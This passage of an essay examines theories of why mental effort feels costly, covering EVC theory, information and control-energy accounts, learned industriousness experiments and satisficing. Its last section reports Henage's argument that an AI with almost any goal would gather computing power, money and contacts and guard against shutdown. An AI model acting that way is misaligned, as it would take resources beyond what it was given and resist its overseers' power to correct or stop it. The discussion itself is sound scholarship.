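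In *Lesions of anterior cingulate cortex disrupt an electrophysiological signature of goal completion*, Oerlemans, Alejandro and colleagues (2026) measured an electrical brain response to feedback in 68 stroke patients. This response differs depending on whether the person has succeeded. Its peak was about 0.05 microvolts in patients with damage to the rear part of the right anterior cingulate and 0.81 in the others. Only six patients had damage there, and the study did not measure effort. The result supports the idea that the region helps to track success, but many theories besides EVC also require this.

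EVC theory could describe people's choices well even if it is wrong about the dACC, since several regions might share the calculation. Evidence that the dACC responds to rewards and difficulty would not show that the theory is right about those choices.

### Why is someone not trying?

It is often hard to tell from people's choices why they exert little effort. In the first example, suppose someone uses level 1 when success pays 4, although the table recommends level 2. Control may cost them more, they may care less about the reward, or they may doubt that control will help much:

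| Explanation | EVC of level 0 | EVC of level 1 | EVC of level 2 | EVC of level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control costs them four times as much | 2.00 | 2.80 | 2.72 | 1.96 |
| They value the reward a quarter as much | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.49 |
| They think control improves their chances a quarter as much | 2.00 | 2.20 | 2.18 | 1.99 |

Level 1 is best in every row. Changing the pay would not reveal which explanation is true either. Suppose *v* is how much a person values each unit of pay, *k* is how effective they think control is, and *c* is how costly they find it. The best level depends only on the pay and on *kv*/*c*, so doubling *c* has the same effect as halving *k* or *v*, whatever the pay. Economists and statisticians call it an identification problem when the data fit several explanations equally well.

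To solve this problem, researchers need separate measurements. They could measure how much people value the money by having them choose between payments that require no effort, such as a small sum now and a larger one next week. They could also ask people how likely they think they are to succeed at each level of control. Once researchers know *v* and *k*, the remaining differences in effort are better evidence about cost.

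A person who performs poorly may also be trying but lack ability. Psychologists used to explain differences in performance mainly by people's mental capacity and things that might reduce it, such as hunger or tiredness. Shenhav (2021) notes that they now widely accept motivation as an equally important cause, but still don't understand well how people become motivated to exert effort.

A brain stimulation experiment shows that the problem remains even when researchers vary pay and effort separately. Vural, Drexler and colleagues (2026), in *Changing the motivation for mental work with temporal interference stimulation*, had 33 volunteers choose between harder and easier N-back tasks for different amounts of money. They passed two weak electric currents through the scalp, one at 600 cycles per second and the other at 606. Where the currents overlap, they produce a rhythm of six cycles per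 second, and the researchers positioned the electrodes to make this rhythm strongest in the striatum, a structure deep in the brain that responds to rewards.

Under stimulation, differences in pay and effort both influenced people's choices more. Activity in the striatum also became more closely linked to activity in the anterior cingulate. Vural and colleagues conclude that the striatum represents both the benefits and the drawbacks of an action. But the stimulation might only have made people choose more consistently. People who choose at random less often will appear more sensitive to both pay and effort, even if they care about each as much as before.

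### Where does EVC theory get the cost?

EVC theory explains how people respond to the cost of control, but not why control has a cost. Shenhav and colleagues presume that the cost rises with the intensity of the control signal, and cite as evidence that people avoid demanding tasks. Four years later, *Toward a Rational and Mechanistic Account of Mental Effort* (2017), a review led by Shenhav, still described it as unclear what limits people's capacity for control and why they experience control as costly.

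This makes the theory very flexible. If the cost column in the first table contained negative numbers, the same equation would describe someone who enjoys hard thinking. To predict that the 3-back has a higher cost than the 1-back, researchers need to work out the costs before they see which task people avoid. The bottleneck account, in which tasks compete for shared representations, is one attempt to do this. A second account measures the cost by how far a person departs from a default, and a third by how hard it is for the brain to reach a particular state.

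### Is effort the cost of changing one's mind?

On the information account, effort depends on how far people move from what they would do or believe by default. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. If *q*ᵢ is the default probability of option *i* and *p*ᵢ is its probability after the person has thought about it, the cost in bits is

Σ *p*ᵢ log₂(*p*ᵢ/*q*ᵢ).

Suppose a person shown the word "red" in green ink would, by default, name the ink with probability 0.1 and read the word with probability 0.9. Always naming the ink then takes log₂(1/0.1), or about 3.3 bits of effort, while always reading the word takes log₂(1/0.9), or about 0.15 bits. The effort rises faster as the person approaches certainty. Naming the ink half the time takes about 0.74 bits, and naming it 90% of the time takes about 2.5. Going from 90% to 100% correct therefore takes about as much additional effort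 as going from 10% to 50%. A person who weighs this effort against the reward will usually accept some errors.

The best balance follows from a short derivation. Suppose *U*ᵢ is the utility of option *i*, meaning how much the person values it, and each unit of information costs 1/*β*. Natural logarithms make the algebra simpler and change only the size of the unit. The person chooses the probabilities that maximize

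Σ *p*ᵢ*U*ᵢ − (1/*β*) Σ *p*ᵢ ln(*p*ᵢ/*q*ᵢ).

Raising *p*ᵢ slightly brings in utility at the rate *U*ᵢ and adds cost at the rate (1/*β*)[ln(*p*ᵢ/*q*ᵢ) + 1]. At the best balance, the difference between these must be the same for every option, because otherwise the person could do better by shifting probability from one option to another. If *λ* is that common difference, then

*U*ᵢ − (1/*β*)[ln(*p*ᵢ/*q*ᵢ) + 1] = *λ*.

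Rearranging gives ln(*p*ᵢ/*q*ᵢ) = *βU*ᵢ − *βλ* − 1. The last two terms are the same for every option, so *p*ᵢ is proportional to *q*ᵢ*e*^(*βU*ᵢ). Since the probabilities must add up to 1,

*p*ᵢ = *q*ᵢ*e*^(*βU*ᵢ) / Σⱼ *q*ⱼ*e*^(*βU*ⱼ).

The person starts with the default probability of each option, multiplies it by *e*^(*βU*), and rescales the results. If naming the ink has a utility of 1 and reading the word has a utility of 0, the rule gives:

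| *β* | Probability of naming the ink |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0.23 |
| 2 | 0.45 |
| 5 | 0.94 |
| 10 | more than 0.999 |

When *β* is zero, information is too expensive to use and the person follows their default. As *β* grows, the rule approaches maximizing. For any two options *a* and *b*,

*p*ₐ/*p*ᵦ = (*q*ₐ/*q*ᵦ) × *e*^(*β*(*U*ₐ − *U*ᵦ)).

If *a* is even slightly better than *b*, this ratio grows without limit as *β* does, so the person becomes almost certain to choose the best option. They never choose an option whose default probability is zero, even if it is the best.

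Higher stakes have the same effect as a smaller penalty on information. Because *β* and *U* appear only as a product, multiplying every utility by ten is equivalent to dividing the penalty by ten. As in EVC theory, the penalty restrains people when little is at stake and matters less as the stakes rise. The same identification problem also arises, since choices alone can't show whether someone cares more about the outcome or faces a smaller penalty.

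Maramotti and colleagues used a model of this general kind to investigate what people do when someone tells them to try harder. The model has one number for motivation to be right and another for the strength of the reading habit, so they could test which changed in the volunteers in their Stroop experiment. They found strong evidence that motivation increased. The estimated probability that the strength of the habit also changed was 65%, below the 90% they required. This makes sense if people can decide to care more about a task but can't quickly change a habit built up over years.

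However, these numbers did not correlate with people's own ratings of effort. The researchers also did not vary the pay or ask people how motivated they were, so the number they call motivation might instead reflect something else, such as information being easier to process. The results support the model more as a description of speed and accuracy than as an explanation of why effort feels unpleasant.

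A more basic objection to the information account is that the same change in belief can take very different amounts of work. Suppose someone starts with no idea which of 1,000 numbers is the answer to 17 × 24. Whether they work out that it is 408 or hear it from a friend, their beliefs move from 1,000 equally likely answers to one, which is about 10 bits, but only the calculation is hard. A defender could add up the bits for each step in the calculation, but would then need to know which steps the brain takes. Otto and colleagues similarly note that the effort needed to change a belief may depend on how the brain carries out the change.

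### What the information account predicts for the N-back

The information account also has some difficulty with the N-back. The person only has to answer "match" or "no match", and if those answers are equally likely by default, choosing between them takes 1 bit whatever N is. Otto and colleagues suggest that the number of bits rises with N because the person's final state has to include the last N letters as well as the answer. With eight equally likely letters, knowing one letter takes 3 bits, so knowing the last three takes 9.

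Whether the predicted effort rises with N therefore depends on what the person already remembers. If a person doing the 3-back already remembers the previous letters, a new letter adds only 3 bits, the same as in the 1-back. The predicted effort increases with N only if the brain must also do something with the older letters each time, such as updating their positions or comparing them with the new one. That is plausible, but it doesn't follow from the formula alone.

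The account also doesn't explain why people would rather update what they remember than hold it for longer. If effort came only from changing beliefs, holding an unchanged list should take no effort.

### Are some brain states harder to reach?

Network control theory suggests why holding something in mind might take effort. Engineers use it to calculate how much input a network needs to get from one state to another. In the brain, the network is the wiring between regions, and a state is the pattern of activity across them at a given moment. Otto and colleagues describe automatic processing as movement to states that are easy to reach, and controlled processing as movement to states that are hard to reach or tend to fade.

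A model with a single region shows the idea. Suppose its activity *x* changes according to

*x*(next) = *ax* + *u*,

where *a* is the fraction of activity that remains from one moment to the next and *u* is an input that pushes it up or down. A common measure of the total energy required is the sum of *u*² over time. To hold activity at 1 when *a* is 0.9, the brain must add 0.1 at each moment, which takes 0.01 units of energy. When *a* is 0.5, it must add 0.5, which takes 0.25 units. The less stable state needs 25 times as much energy to hold, even though the level of activity is the same.

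This account predicts that the 3-back will take more effort than the 1-back because remembering more letters in order requires patterns that are less stable and further from those the brain would otherwise produce. It also explains why holding the same list for longer would be unpleasant, since the brain must keep the pattern from fading.

Some evidence from the brain's wiring fits. Otto and colleagues describe a study by Gu and colleagues that used scans of the connections between brain regions to calculate which regions could best steer the brain towards different states. Regions involved in cognitive control could best push the brain into states that are hard to reach, while regions that tend to be active when people let their minds wander could best move it among states that are easy to reach. The calculation only concerns what the wiring would allow, so it doesn't show that people dislike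 using those connections.

The word "energy" could also be misleading. In the model, it is the sum of squared inputs, and nobody has shown that it corresponds to the glucose the brain burns. Otto and colleagues think that both this account and the information account trace effort to the use of physical energy. If so, both have the same problem as the fuel explanation, since the brain's energy use doesn't match how effortful a task feels. Treating control energy as something the brain estimates, rather than fuel it burns, could avoid this problem but would require an explanation of why the brain makes that estimate.

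Flow is another difficulty, because people in flow may use a lot of control without feeling much effort. Otto and colleagues discuss the possibility that the brain compares the energy it spends with the progress it can detect, so that work feels effortful when it seems inefficient. A chess player who sees their position improving might feel little effort, while someone losing track of the letters in a 3-back would feel a lot. This fits evidence that people become worse at judging their own performance as tasks get harder. But it changes the theory, since felt effort would no longer depend on control energy alone.

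### How could researchers tell these accounts apart?

Otto and colleagues propose calculating all three costs from the same recordings of brain activity, made just before and just after each letter of an N-back task. The three are the tightness of the bottleneck, an information cost based on how much the distribution of brain states changes, and a control energy based on how far the brain's state has to move given its wiring. Researchers would then test which one best predicts how effortful people find each level of the task and how much they will give up to avoid it.

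In Otto and colleagues' simulations, the 2-back network had a higher information cost and control energy than the 1-back network because it also had to store the previous letter for later use, even though that letter didn't affect the current answer. As a result, it had more distinct states to move between, and each letter changed its state more.

Every account predicts more effort for the 2-back than the 1-back, so a useful test has to compare how much effort rises from one level to the next, or how it differs between people. The levels where people struggle could be especially informative. If effort ratings level off above the 4-back because people stop trying harder, their brain activity should contain less information about the earlier letters than the task requires, and the calculated costs should also level off, which a formula based only on N would not predict.

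Even so, the information and control accounts may turn out to be hard to separate. Otto and colleagues note that one can often rewrite the energy needed to control a system as a Kullback–Leibler divergence. In the single-region model, suppose that activity would normally move to *ax*, plus or minus some random variation with variance *σ*². An input *u* shifts the whole bell curve of likely states by *u*. The divergence between the original curve and the shifted one is

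*u*²/(2*σ*²),

which is the control energy multiplied by a constant. If the default is what the brain's activity would do without any input, then preventing a memory from fading has an information cost at every moment, and the preference for updating over holding no longer counts against the information account.

The accounts make different predictions only when researchers define the default in advance. If they define it as the answer a person would give out of habit, holding a list in memory should take no effort and overriding a strong habit should take a lot. If they define it as the path the brain's activity would take on its own, holding a list should take more effort the faster that activity fades. To test this second prediction, researchers could have people remember the same letters for different lengths of time, measure how quickly each person's pattern of activity fades during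 short delays, and see whether those whose patterns fade fastest will pay the most to avoid long delays.

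## Is the cost of effort learned?

The accounts so far trace the cost of effort to some limit on the brain, such as its fuel, capacity or wiring. People might instead learn the cost from experience, much as someone can learn to dislike a food that once made them ill. If so, the cost should fall when effort is rewarded, and this reduction should carry over to new tasks. The cost should then gradually return to its earlier level when the rewards stop.

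### Rewarding effort in rats and children

Eisenberger (1992) proposes in *Learned Industriousness* that effort feels similar across very different tasks, and that this feeling can become a secondary reward, something that is rewarding because food, money or praise has often followed it. If hard work is repeatedly rewarded, effort should become less unpleasant, and the person or animal should work harder at other tasks too. Rewarding very little work should have the opposite effect.

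In one of his experiments, rats chose between pressing a stiff lever for two food pellets and a light lever for one. Some of them then had to make five round trips in a runway for each pellet. When they went back to the levers, they chose the stiff one more often than before, and the change lasted through 12 test sessions. Rats that had earned a pellet for every round trip, or had received free food at the same intervals, did not change their choices.

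Schoolchildren behaved similarly. They chose between copying nonsense words for a larger sum of money and waiting for a smaller one. Over the next several days, some earned money for high performance in counting, picture-memory and shape-matching tasks. Afterwards, these children chose copying more often, while children who had earned money for low performance did not.

The rats and children may have only learned a rule, such as "hard work is rewarded", without finding effort any less unpleasant. Eisenberger replies that they had already tried both options many times and knew the reward for each. That makes it less likely that they were relying on a new rule, though they could still have formed a habit of picking the harder option.

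The 12 test sessions also don't show that the change lasts once rewards stop, because the stiff lever still gave twice as much reward. A hospital study offers weak evidence that such a change may fade. An attendant asked depressed patients for help with chores, thanking some after every chore and others only after four or five. The second group later spent longer sorting cards for a psychologist. Their sorting time fell over four sessions but stayed above the other patients'. The training may have been wearing off, or they may just have been getting tired of the cards.

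Training also affected whether people cheated. Students who had first solved difficult problems were less likely than others to claim falsely that they had solved nearly impossible anagrams. If effort had become less unpleasant for them, they would have had less reason to avoid it by cheating.

### Paying adults for effort

Clay, Mlynski and colleagues (2022) ran a modern test in *Rewarding cognitive effort increases the intrinsic value of mental labor*. In the laboratory, 121 people did 15 short blocks of the 1-back, 2-back and 3-back memory tasks, earning up to 60 cents per block. The researchers estimated effort from the pre-ejection period, the delay between the electrical signal that starts a heartbeat and the moment blood leaves the heart. This delay shortens when the heart contracts more forcefully. One group earned more for greater effort, while the other received random amounts.

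Everyone then did 50 addition problems and chose the difficulty, from level 1 to level 5. They knew they would get no pay or feedback. The group that had earned money for effort chose an average level of 3.10, compared with 2.87 in the other group. The difference was significant after the researchers adjusted for how good people thought they were at maths (*p* = 0.029), but not before (*p* = 0.055).

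Five online experiments with 1,457 people gave a pooled effect of *d* = 0.22 (95% CI 0.12 to 0.33). At that size, a random person from the effort group had about a 56% chance of choosing harder problems than a random person from the other group. Only two of the five experiments were statistically significant on their own, which is unsurprising because four of them had about 240 people each, and an experiment of that size would detect such a small effect only about 40% of the time.

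People in the effort group were about as accurate as the others on problems of the same difficulty, so they don't seem to have picked hard problems and then stopped trying. But it is less clear that the researchers rewarded effort. In the laboratory, the effort group earned 1 to 5 cents for a 1-back block, 10 to 15 for a 2-back block and 40 to 60 for a 3-back block, and the heart measurements mainly determined the amount within each range. Someone who made only a modest effort at the 3-back therefore earned at least eight times as much as someone who strained at the 1-back. Online, the researchers couldn't take heart measurements, so pay depended on difficulty alone.

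People may therefore have learned to associate difficult tasks with money, and kept choosing them out of habit. Clay and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but doubt that such short training could create a habit. The same doubt applies to their own explanation, which also assumes that about 15 minutes of training had a lasting effect, in this case on how much people value effort.

Later evidence is weaker. Lin, Westbrook, Fan and Inzlicht (2024) compared rewards for effort with rewards for performance. *A Comment on "An Experimental Manipulation of the Value of Effort"* (Brooker and Lo Iacono, 2025) reports that Lin and colleagues found limited evidence that people kept choosing harder tasks after the rewards stopped, and mixed evidence that the preference carried over to an unrelated task. Brooker and Lo Iacono reproduced the main results from the original data and found that they held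 up under different statistical assumptions. This makes a calculation error unlikely, but it doesn't show that the experiment would give the same result with new participants.

In *An 8-week jump training did not boost effort value*, the training did not reliably change how much students valued physical effort or how hard they worked at a different physical task. This is only weak evidence against learned industriousness, because the study tested regular exposure to effort, whereas Eisenberger's theory requires the effort to be rewarded.

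### Can effort become pleasant?

People can choose a harder task without enjoying it. *The pleasure of effort* (Kraus, Mlynski and colleagues, 2025) looked for signs of enjoyment in 194 people. One group earned a cent on the N-back for every 0.2 milliseconds by which their pre-ejection period shortened. Each person in the other group received the same amounts as someone in the first group, but in a random order. This design comes closer to rewarding effort itself, because pay was not based on a block's difficulty.

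Everyone then did easy and hard maths problems for no reward, while electrodes recorded the muscles used for smiling and frowning. After hard problems, the smiling muscle was more active in the group that had earned money for effort. The groups did not differ in smiling-muscle activity before or during the problems, or in frowning-muscle activity at any stage. They also gave similar ratings of how much they wanted to do the problems and how much they liked them.

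The smiles could reflect relief that a hard problem was over. Kraus and colleagues argue against this because, in the effort group, people whose smiling muscle was more active on average liked hard problems more. But this result compares different people. From one problem to the next, the link between a person's smiles and their liking did not differ significantly between groups or difficulty levels. Both groups worked about equally hard, though, so relief alone doesn't explain why one group smiled more. The training may have changed how people felt after hard work, but there is little sign that it made them look forward to it.

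By contrast, Inzlicht and colleagues argue that people can value effort before they begin. They use the term "effort paradox" for the way people avoid effort in some cases and seek it in others, as ultramarathon runners do. People also tend to value results more if they worked hard for them. Learned industriousness could explain part of this, since someone whose hard work has often succeeded might come to find effort itself appealing. But a runner might also dislike the effort and put up with it for the pride of finishing.

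*Cognitive effort investment* notes that people with more self-control tend to avoid demanding tasks less. Eisenberger suggests that upbringing contributes to differences in how much people avoid effort. He cites surveys and case studies in which almost all exceptionally hard-working employees had grown up with strong rewards for high performance. But hard-working parents may both reward effort and pass on genes that make effort easier, so this evidence doesn't show that the rewards made the employees hard-working.

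Enjoyment of effort can also change while a task feels just as effortful. In *Breaking Procrastination Down*, people who divided a task into smaller parts and received rewards enjoyed effort more than a comparison group did (average ratings of 5.39 and 4.67), though both groups found the task about equally effortful. The rewards may not have caused the difference, because people who divided the task without receiving rewards did not differ significantly from either group.

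### Learning when effort pays

A person who works harder after training may have become more skilled, may find effort less unpleasant, or may expect it to achieve more. *Training Willpower* (Audiffren, André and Baumeister, 2022) argues that practice can lower the cost of effort by making the brain more efficient, and that rewards can raise the value of effort. Greater skill is unlikely to explain Clay and colleagues' result, since both groups practised the same N-back tasks.

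The third possibility is the basis of a model by Lieder, Shenhav and colleagues (2018), in *Rational metareasoning and the plasticity of cognitive control*. Their learned-value-of-control model extends EVC theory. Calculating the payoff of control afresh each time could take too long, so the model assumes that people learn to predict it from features of the situation. Leaving out some terms, including a charge for time, the predicted value of using an amount *c* of control is

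value(*c*) = (*w*₀ + *w*₁*f*₁ + *w*₂*f*₂ + …) × *c* − cost(*c*).

Each *f* is 1 if a feature is present and 0 if it isn't, and each *w* is how much that feature adds to the expected value of control. *w*₀ is the baseline value that people expect regardless of the features. After each attempt, they compare the result with their prediction and adjust the weights. The model also makes their choices somewhat random, so they sometimes try hard when they aren't sure it will be worthwhile, and can discover that it is.

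Suppose writing a careful report has an effort cost of 2, and a new employee expects no benefit from it. Their manager's praise for a careful report is actually worth 5 to them. If they correct a fifth of the error in their expectation after each careful report, the payoff they expect rises from 0 to 1.00, then 1.80, then 2.44. They have to write the first three out of curiosity, because the expected payoff doesn't exceed the cost until after the third. They may then write careful reports for another manager who resembles the first.

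The model explained the results better than two simpler learning models in five experiments on attention and on tasks like the Stroop. But it keeps the cost of using control fixed. The employee becomes willing to work hard because the expected payoff rises by 2.44 while the cost stays at 2. Lowering the cost to zero would also have made them willing, so the identification problem arises here too.

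This makes it hard to conclude from Clay and colleagues' experiments that people learned a lower cost of effort. Participants knew that the maths problems paid nothing, but an expectation they formed during the N-back might still have influenced them. Without feedback on the maths, they had little chance to correct it.

Bustamante, Lieder and colleagues (2021) tested the model in *Learning to Overexert Cognitive Control in a Stroop Task*. For each coloured word, people chose whether to name the colour or read the word, and only one choice earned points. At first, certain colours and certain words each signalled that naming the colour would earn points. Later, when one of these colours appeared with one of these words, reading the word earned points instead.

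A person who simply adds up the value of each feature cannot learn this pattern. Let *w* be the expected gain from naming instead of reading when neither signal is present, *a* and *b* the amounts that the colour and the word add, and *k* the extra effort cost of naming. To choose correctly every time, the person would need

- *w* < *k* with neither signal,
- *w* + *a* > *k* with only the colour,
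- *w* + *b* > *k* with only the word,
- *w* + *a* + *b* < *k* with both.

Adding the first and last conditions gives 2*w* + *a* + *b* < 2*k*, which contradicts the sum of the middle two, 2*w* + *a* + *b* > 2*k*.

As the model predicts, people named the colour too often when both signals were present, even though reading was easier and paid more. They made this mistake more often if they had seen more items with only one signal. This shows that people can apply what they learned about when to use control to situations where it no longer holds. But people might make the same mistake when learning about two equally easy tasks, so the result doesn't show that naming the colour had become less unpleasant.

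### Do beliefs about willpower matter?

People can also learn about effort from what others say. One view is that people who believe willpower runs out find demanding tasks more effortful and need more rest afterwards. If so, changing that belief might make these tasks feel less effortful, without any reward for effort.

The 2021 replication by Vohs and colleagues gives this view little support, since ego depletion did not depend on people's beliefs about willpower. If the small average effect hid a large effect among people who think willpower is limited, their results should have differed from everyone else's. But the experiment measured how one task affected the next, so beliefs could still change how unpleasant the first task feels.

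What children tell themselves about effort may affect how far effort training carries over to other tasks. In another of Eisenberger's experiments, children earned money for remembering large numbers of pictures. Some learned to tell themselves that trying hard helped them remember pictures, and others learned to tell themselves that it helped them do well in all their school work. The second group was later the most willing to copy nonsense words for a larger reward. But no group learned the broader phrase without also earning money for the harder memory task, so the phrase might have encouraged the children even without the training.

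### A built-in signal that experience adjusts

Clay and colleagues suggest that people may have no inborn tendency to avoid effort. People fail at hard tasks more often than easy ones, and schools and employers usually reward success, so people could learn to treat effort as a sign that they will fail. This is possible, but the experiments show only that rewards can shift people's choices a little. The participants were adults with a lifetime of experience with effort, so the results can't show how they would have felt about effort without that experience.

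In Eisenberger's theory, learning acts on a feeling that already gets stronger as a task demands more, and rewards change the value of that feeling. He also expects people and animals to prefer the easier of two equally rewarded tasks even after training. Clay and colleagues' results may be compatible with this, even though people in their study chose hard maths problems when no level of the task paid anything. The untrained group also chose problems near the middle of the range, perhaps out of interest or pride. Training might have slightly reduced the cost of effort and let those motives count for more, without making effort attractive in itself.

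The evidence fits better with an intermediate view, in which people inherit a default cost for using control, as Carruthers and Williams propose, and experience adjusts it. Similarly, people are born disliking bitter tastes, probably because many poisons are bitter, but many learn to enjoy coffee. The default cost might exist because control has a limited capacity, or because long periods of hard work harm the brain in some way. Experience could then lower the cost where effort is usually rewarded and raise it where effort usually fails.

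To test this view, researchers could train people for several weeks on two unfamiliar tasks that differ in how much they interfere with a second activity, such as remembering a list of words. This interference would show how much of people's limited capacity each task takes up. The researchers would adjust the tasks so that people succeeded equally often at both, and keep the pay and duration the same. Half the participants would earn more on both tasks when they worked harder, while the rest would receive the same amounts at random. Everyone would then choose between the tasks for different amounts of money, sometimes with less offered for the more demanding one.

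| View | Does the task with more interference still cost more after long training? | Does rewarding effort lower the cost? |
|---|---|---|
| The cost follows a real limit directly | Yes | No, unless the limit also changes |
| People learn the whole cost | No | Yes |
| Experience adjusts an inherited signal | Yes | Yes |

The training would have to be long because people would arrive with expectations from similar tasks. Suppose they would initially give up $0.80 to avoid the more demanding task, and each session removes 10% of the remaining learned part of that amount. If all of it is learned, $0.72 would remain after one session and about $0.10 after 20. If $0.50 of it is inherited, $0.77 would remain after one session and about $0.54 after 20. A single short session, like those Clay and colleagues and Kraus and colleagues used, could hardly distinguish these two cases.

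## Is the cost of effort what makes people mild?

People will pay to avoid hard thinking, whether they inherit that dislike or learn it. Henage (2022), in *Laziness in AI*, makes the further claim that this dislike keeps them moderate. He argues that an AI with almost any goal would have reason to gather computing power, money and contacts, and to guard against being shut down. People of ordinary intelligence could pursue power in the same way but rarely do, which Henage attributes to motivation rather than ability. He writes that most people like comfort, fear hard work and are content to do what everyone else is doing, a combination he calls laziness.

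That combination includes more than a dislike of effort. An accountant who works 60 hours a week and doesn't want to run the firm isn't lazy, but is as mild as anyone Henage has in mind.

Mildness can also mean either mild search, which is stopping early when looking for a way to reach a goal, or mild aims, which is not wanting very much. A person can have one without the other. Someone who visits 50 flats before renting a small one has mild aims but searches hard, while someone who puts their savings into the first get-rich scheme they hear about wants a great deal but hardly searches.

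### Stopping at good enough

The idea of satisficing goes back to the economist Herbert Simon, who objected in *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955) to theories in which people know all their options and calculate which is best. He described someone selling a house who receives offers one at a time and must accept or refuse each before seeing the next. The seller settles on an acceptable price, such as $15,000, and takes the first offer that reaches it. Chess players do something similar. Simon estimated that eight moves by each player in the middle of a game can unfold in about 10²⁴ ways, but he needed to examine fewer than 100 of them when he looked for a good move instead of the best one.

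Simon argues that people satisfice because they lack the knowledge and computing capacity to do anything else. Dislike of effort plays no part in his argument. He notes that someone who could measure the cost of searching in the same units as the reward could work out the ideal amount of searching, but he thinks people generally don't know that cost. EVC theory, in which people weigh effort against reward exactly, is closer to the calculating view of people that Simon was arguing against.

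Even someone who finds searching effortless can do best by setting a threshold and stopping early, because offers expire. Simon shows that the seller's ideal threshold on any day is the price they can expect by waiting. Suppose one offer arrives on each of three days, equally likely to be $10,000, $15,000 or $20,000, and the seller must accept the last. Waiting for the third day is worth $15,000 on average, so on the second day the seller should refuse $10,000. Waiting for the second day is therefore worth (15,000 + 15,000 + 20,000)/3, or about $16,700, so on the first day the seller should accept only $20,000.

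Researchers can test whether effort matters as well by making options harder to evaluate. In *Search and Satisficing*, Caplin, Dean and Martin (2011) had students choose between amounts of money written out in words as sums. Each list had 10, 20 or 40 options, and each option contained three or seven additions and subtractions. The average option was worth about $4, and none was worth more than $35. Students could take as long as they liked, and they earned money from two rounds picked at random. Over 657 choices, 22 students missed the best option almost 38% of the time and gave up an average of $3.12 per round. With 40 options and seven operations in each, they missed it 65% of the time.

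A second version, with 76 students, paid for whichever option a student had selected at a random moment within two minutes, so students had a reason to keep the best option they had found selected. Most students moved from worse options to better ones and stopped once they had found one above a certain value. Those who found a good option straight away stopped quickly, so they weren't searching for a fixed time. This threshold rule correctly described about 86% of decisions to stop or continue with the simpler sums and 78% with the harder ones, compared with 50% for random decisions.

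These thresholds can show how large an effort cost would have to be to explain them. If checking one more option costs *c* dollars' worth of effort, a person should stop at the value *v* where the expected improvement from one more option equals *c*. Ignoring the $35 limit, the expected improvement in this experiment is 4*e*^(−*v*/4), so *v* = 4 ln(4/*c*). Working backwards from the thresholds in the version without a time limit gives:

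| Options in the list | Operations per option | Estimated threshold | Effort cost per option that would justify it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3 | $10.05 | $0.32 |
| 10 | 7 | $8.41 | $0.49 |
| 40 | 3 | $16.38 | $0.07 |
| 40 | 7 | $10.39 | $0.30 |

Students settled for less when the sums were harder, as expected if effort is costly. But they held out for more when the lists were longer, even though each sum took just as much work, which the cost of effort alone can't explain. Caplin and colleagues suggest that people follow a rule of thumb from everyday life, where searching more of a large set helps them learn what is available.

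The formula also predicts that when the cost of effort drops to one cent per option, the threshold rises to about $24, and that it keeps rising as the cost falls further. Similarly, the researchers found that students made hardly any mistakes when the options appeared in digits instead of words. To the extent that effort keeps a search mild, making the work easier makes the search less mild.

Other experiments suggest that people stop for a mixture of reasons. Reutskaja, Nagel and colleagues (2011) tracked people's eyes as they chose under time pressure. People were good at picking the best of the items they had looked at, and their decisions to stop combined features of satisficing and optimal search. In *Real-Time Search in the Laboratory and the Market* (Brown, Flinn and Schotter, 2011), people accepted lower and lower wages the longer they searched, although the most profitable threshold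 stayed the same. One explanation the researchers considered is that people respond to the search costs they have already built up.

Costs can also stop a search before it begins. *A Timeline of Cognitive Costs in Decision Making* (Schulze, Aka and colleagues, 2025) reviews research on the costs that arise before, during and after a decision. It argues that researchers have paid too little attention to entry costs, which can keep people from engaging with a decision at all. For example, someone may never claim a tax exemption because the process looks too daunting to think about. Entry costs are some of the best support for Henage, because many people may never seriously consider how they could gain power. But the review warns that people who seem to be avoiding effort may instead be avoiding mistakes.

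The remedies in the review include reminders, good default options and pension calculators. A pension calculator makes it easier to find a good savings plan, but it doesn't give people a reason to want a richer retirement.

### Wanting only so much

People's aims may be mild even when getting more would take no work. Bain and Bongiorno (2022), in *Evidence from 33 countries challenges the assumption of unlimited wants*, asked 7,860 people to imagine their absolutely ideal life and choose a prize in an imaginary lottery. The prizes ran from $10,000 to $100 billion, and the chance of winning was the same for each. Bain (2022), in *How much money do people want to achieve their ideal life?*, explains that the team used a lottery because people might otherwise have thought about the long hours, risky investments or crimes needed to get so much money.

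In 86% of the countries, most people chose $10 million or less. The share who chose $100 billion ranged from 8% to 39%, and these people tended to place more value on power and success. The majority's answers suggest satiation, meaning that beyond some point, having more adds little or nothing. Effort can't easily explain these answers, because a larger prize took no more work to win. But nobody received any money, and some people may have turned down $100 billion because they didn't want the fame or responsibility.

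Satiation also doesn't explain why most people, who have far less than $10 million, don't devote their lives to getting that much. Effort may be part of the reason.

Suppose Ana and Ben both value $1 million at 1 unit and $10 million at 2. Ben values $100 million at 3 and $1 billion at 4, while Ana gets nothing from having more than $10 million. The table shows what each target is worth to them after subtracting the cost of the effort:

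| Target | Effort cost | Ana | Ben | Ana, if effort costs a tenth as much | Ben, if effort costs a tenth as much |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| $10 million | 2.2 | −0.2 | −0.2 | 1.78 | 1.78 |
| $100 million | 3.8 | −1.8 | −0.8 | 1.62 | 2.62 |
| $1 billion | 5.5 | −3.5 | −1.5 | 1.45 | 3.45 |

While the work is hard, Ana and Ben both aim for $1 million, so an observer couldn't tell them apart. When it gets easier, Ana stops at $10 million and Ben goes for $1 billion. Ben had wanted more all along, but the effort required kept him from pursuing it. Making every outcome ten times as valuable would change their choices in the same way as making the work easier.

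Effort could still change people's aims indirectly. Simon suggests that the level people regard as satisfactory rises when they find good options easily and falls when they don't. After years of easy success, even Ana might start to want more than $10 million.

### Conflicting values, norms and lack of means

Three other explanations also predict that most people will be moderate, but they differ from effort cost in what happens when work becomes easy or more is at stake:

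| What holds people back | If effort becomes cheap | If the stakes rise |
|---|---|---|
| Effort cost | Restraint weakens | Restraint weakens |
| Satiation | Restraint remains once they have enough | Restraint remains if the larger prize is more of what they already have enough of |
| Conflicting values | Restraint remains | Restraint weakens if one value starts to outweigh the rest |
| Norms and punishment | Restraint remains | Fear of punishment may give way, but a norm people believe in may hold |
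| Lack of means | Restraint remains unless the same change makes them more capable | People try harder but may still fail |

*To the Fringe and Back* (Kruglanski, Jasko and colleagues, 2017) explains moderation by conflict between people's basic needs. People tend to avoid actions that serve one need while undermining another. A soldier who wants admiration, for example, may avoid reckless heroism because they also want to survive. Extreme behaviour becomes possible when one need dominates the others.

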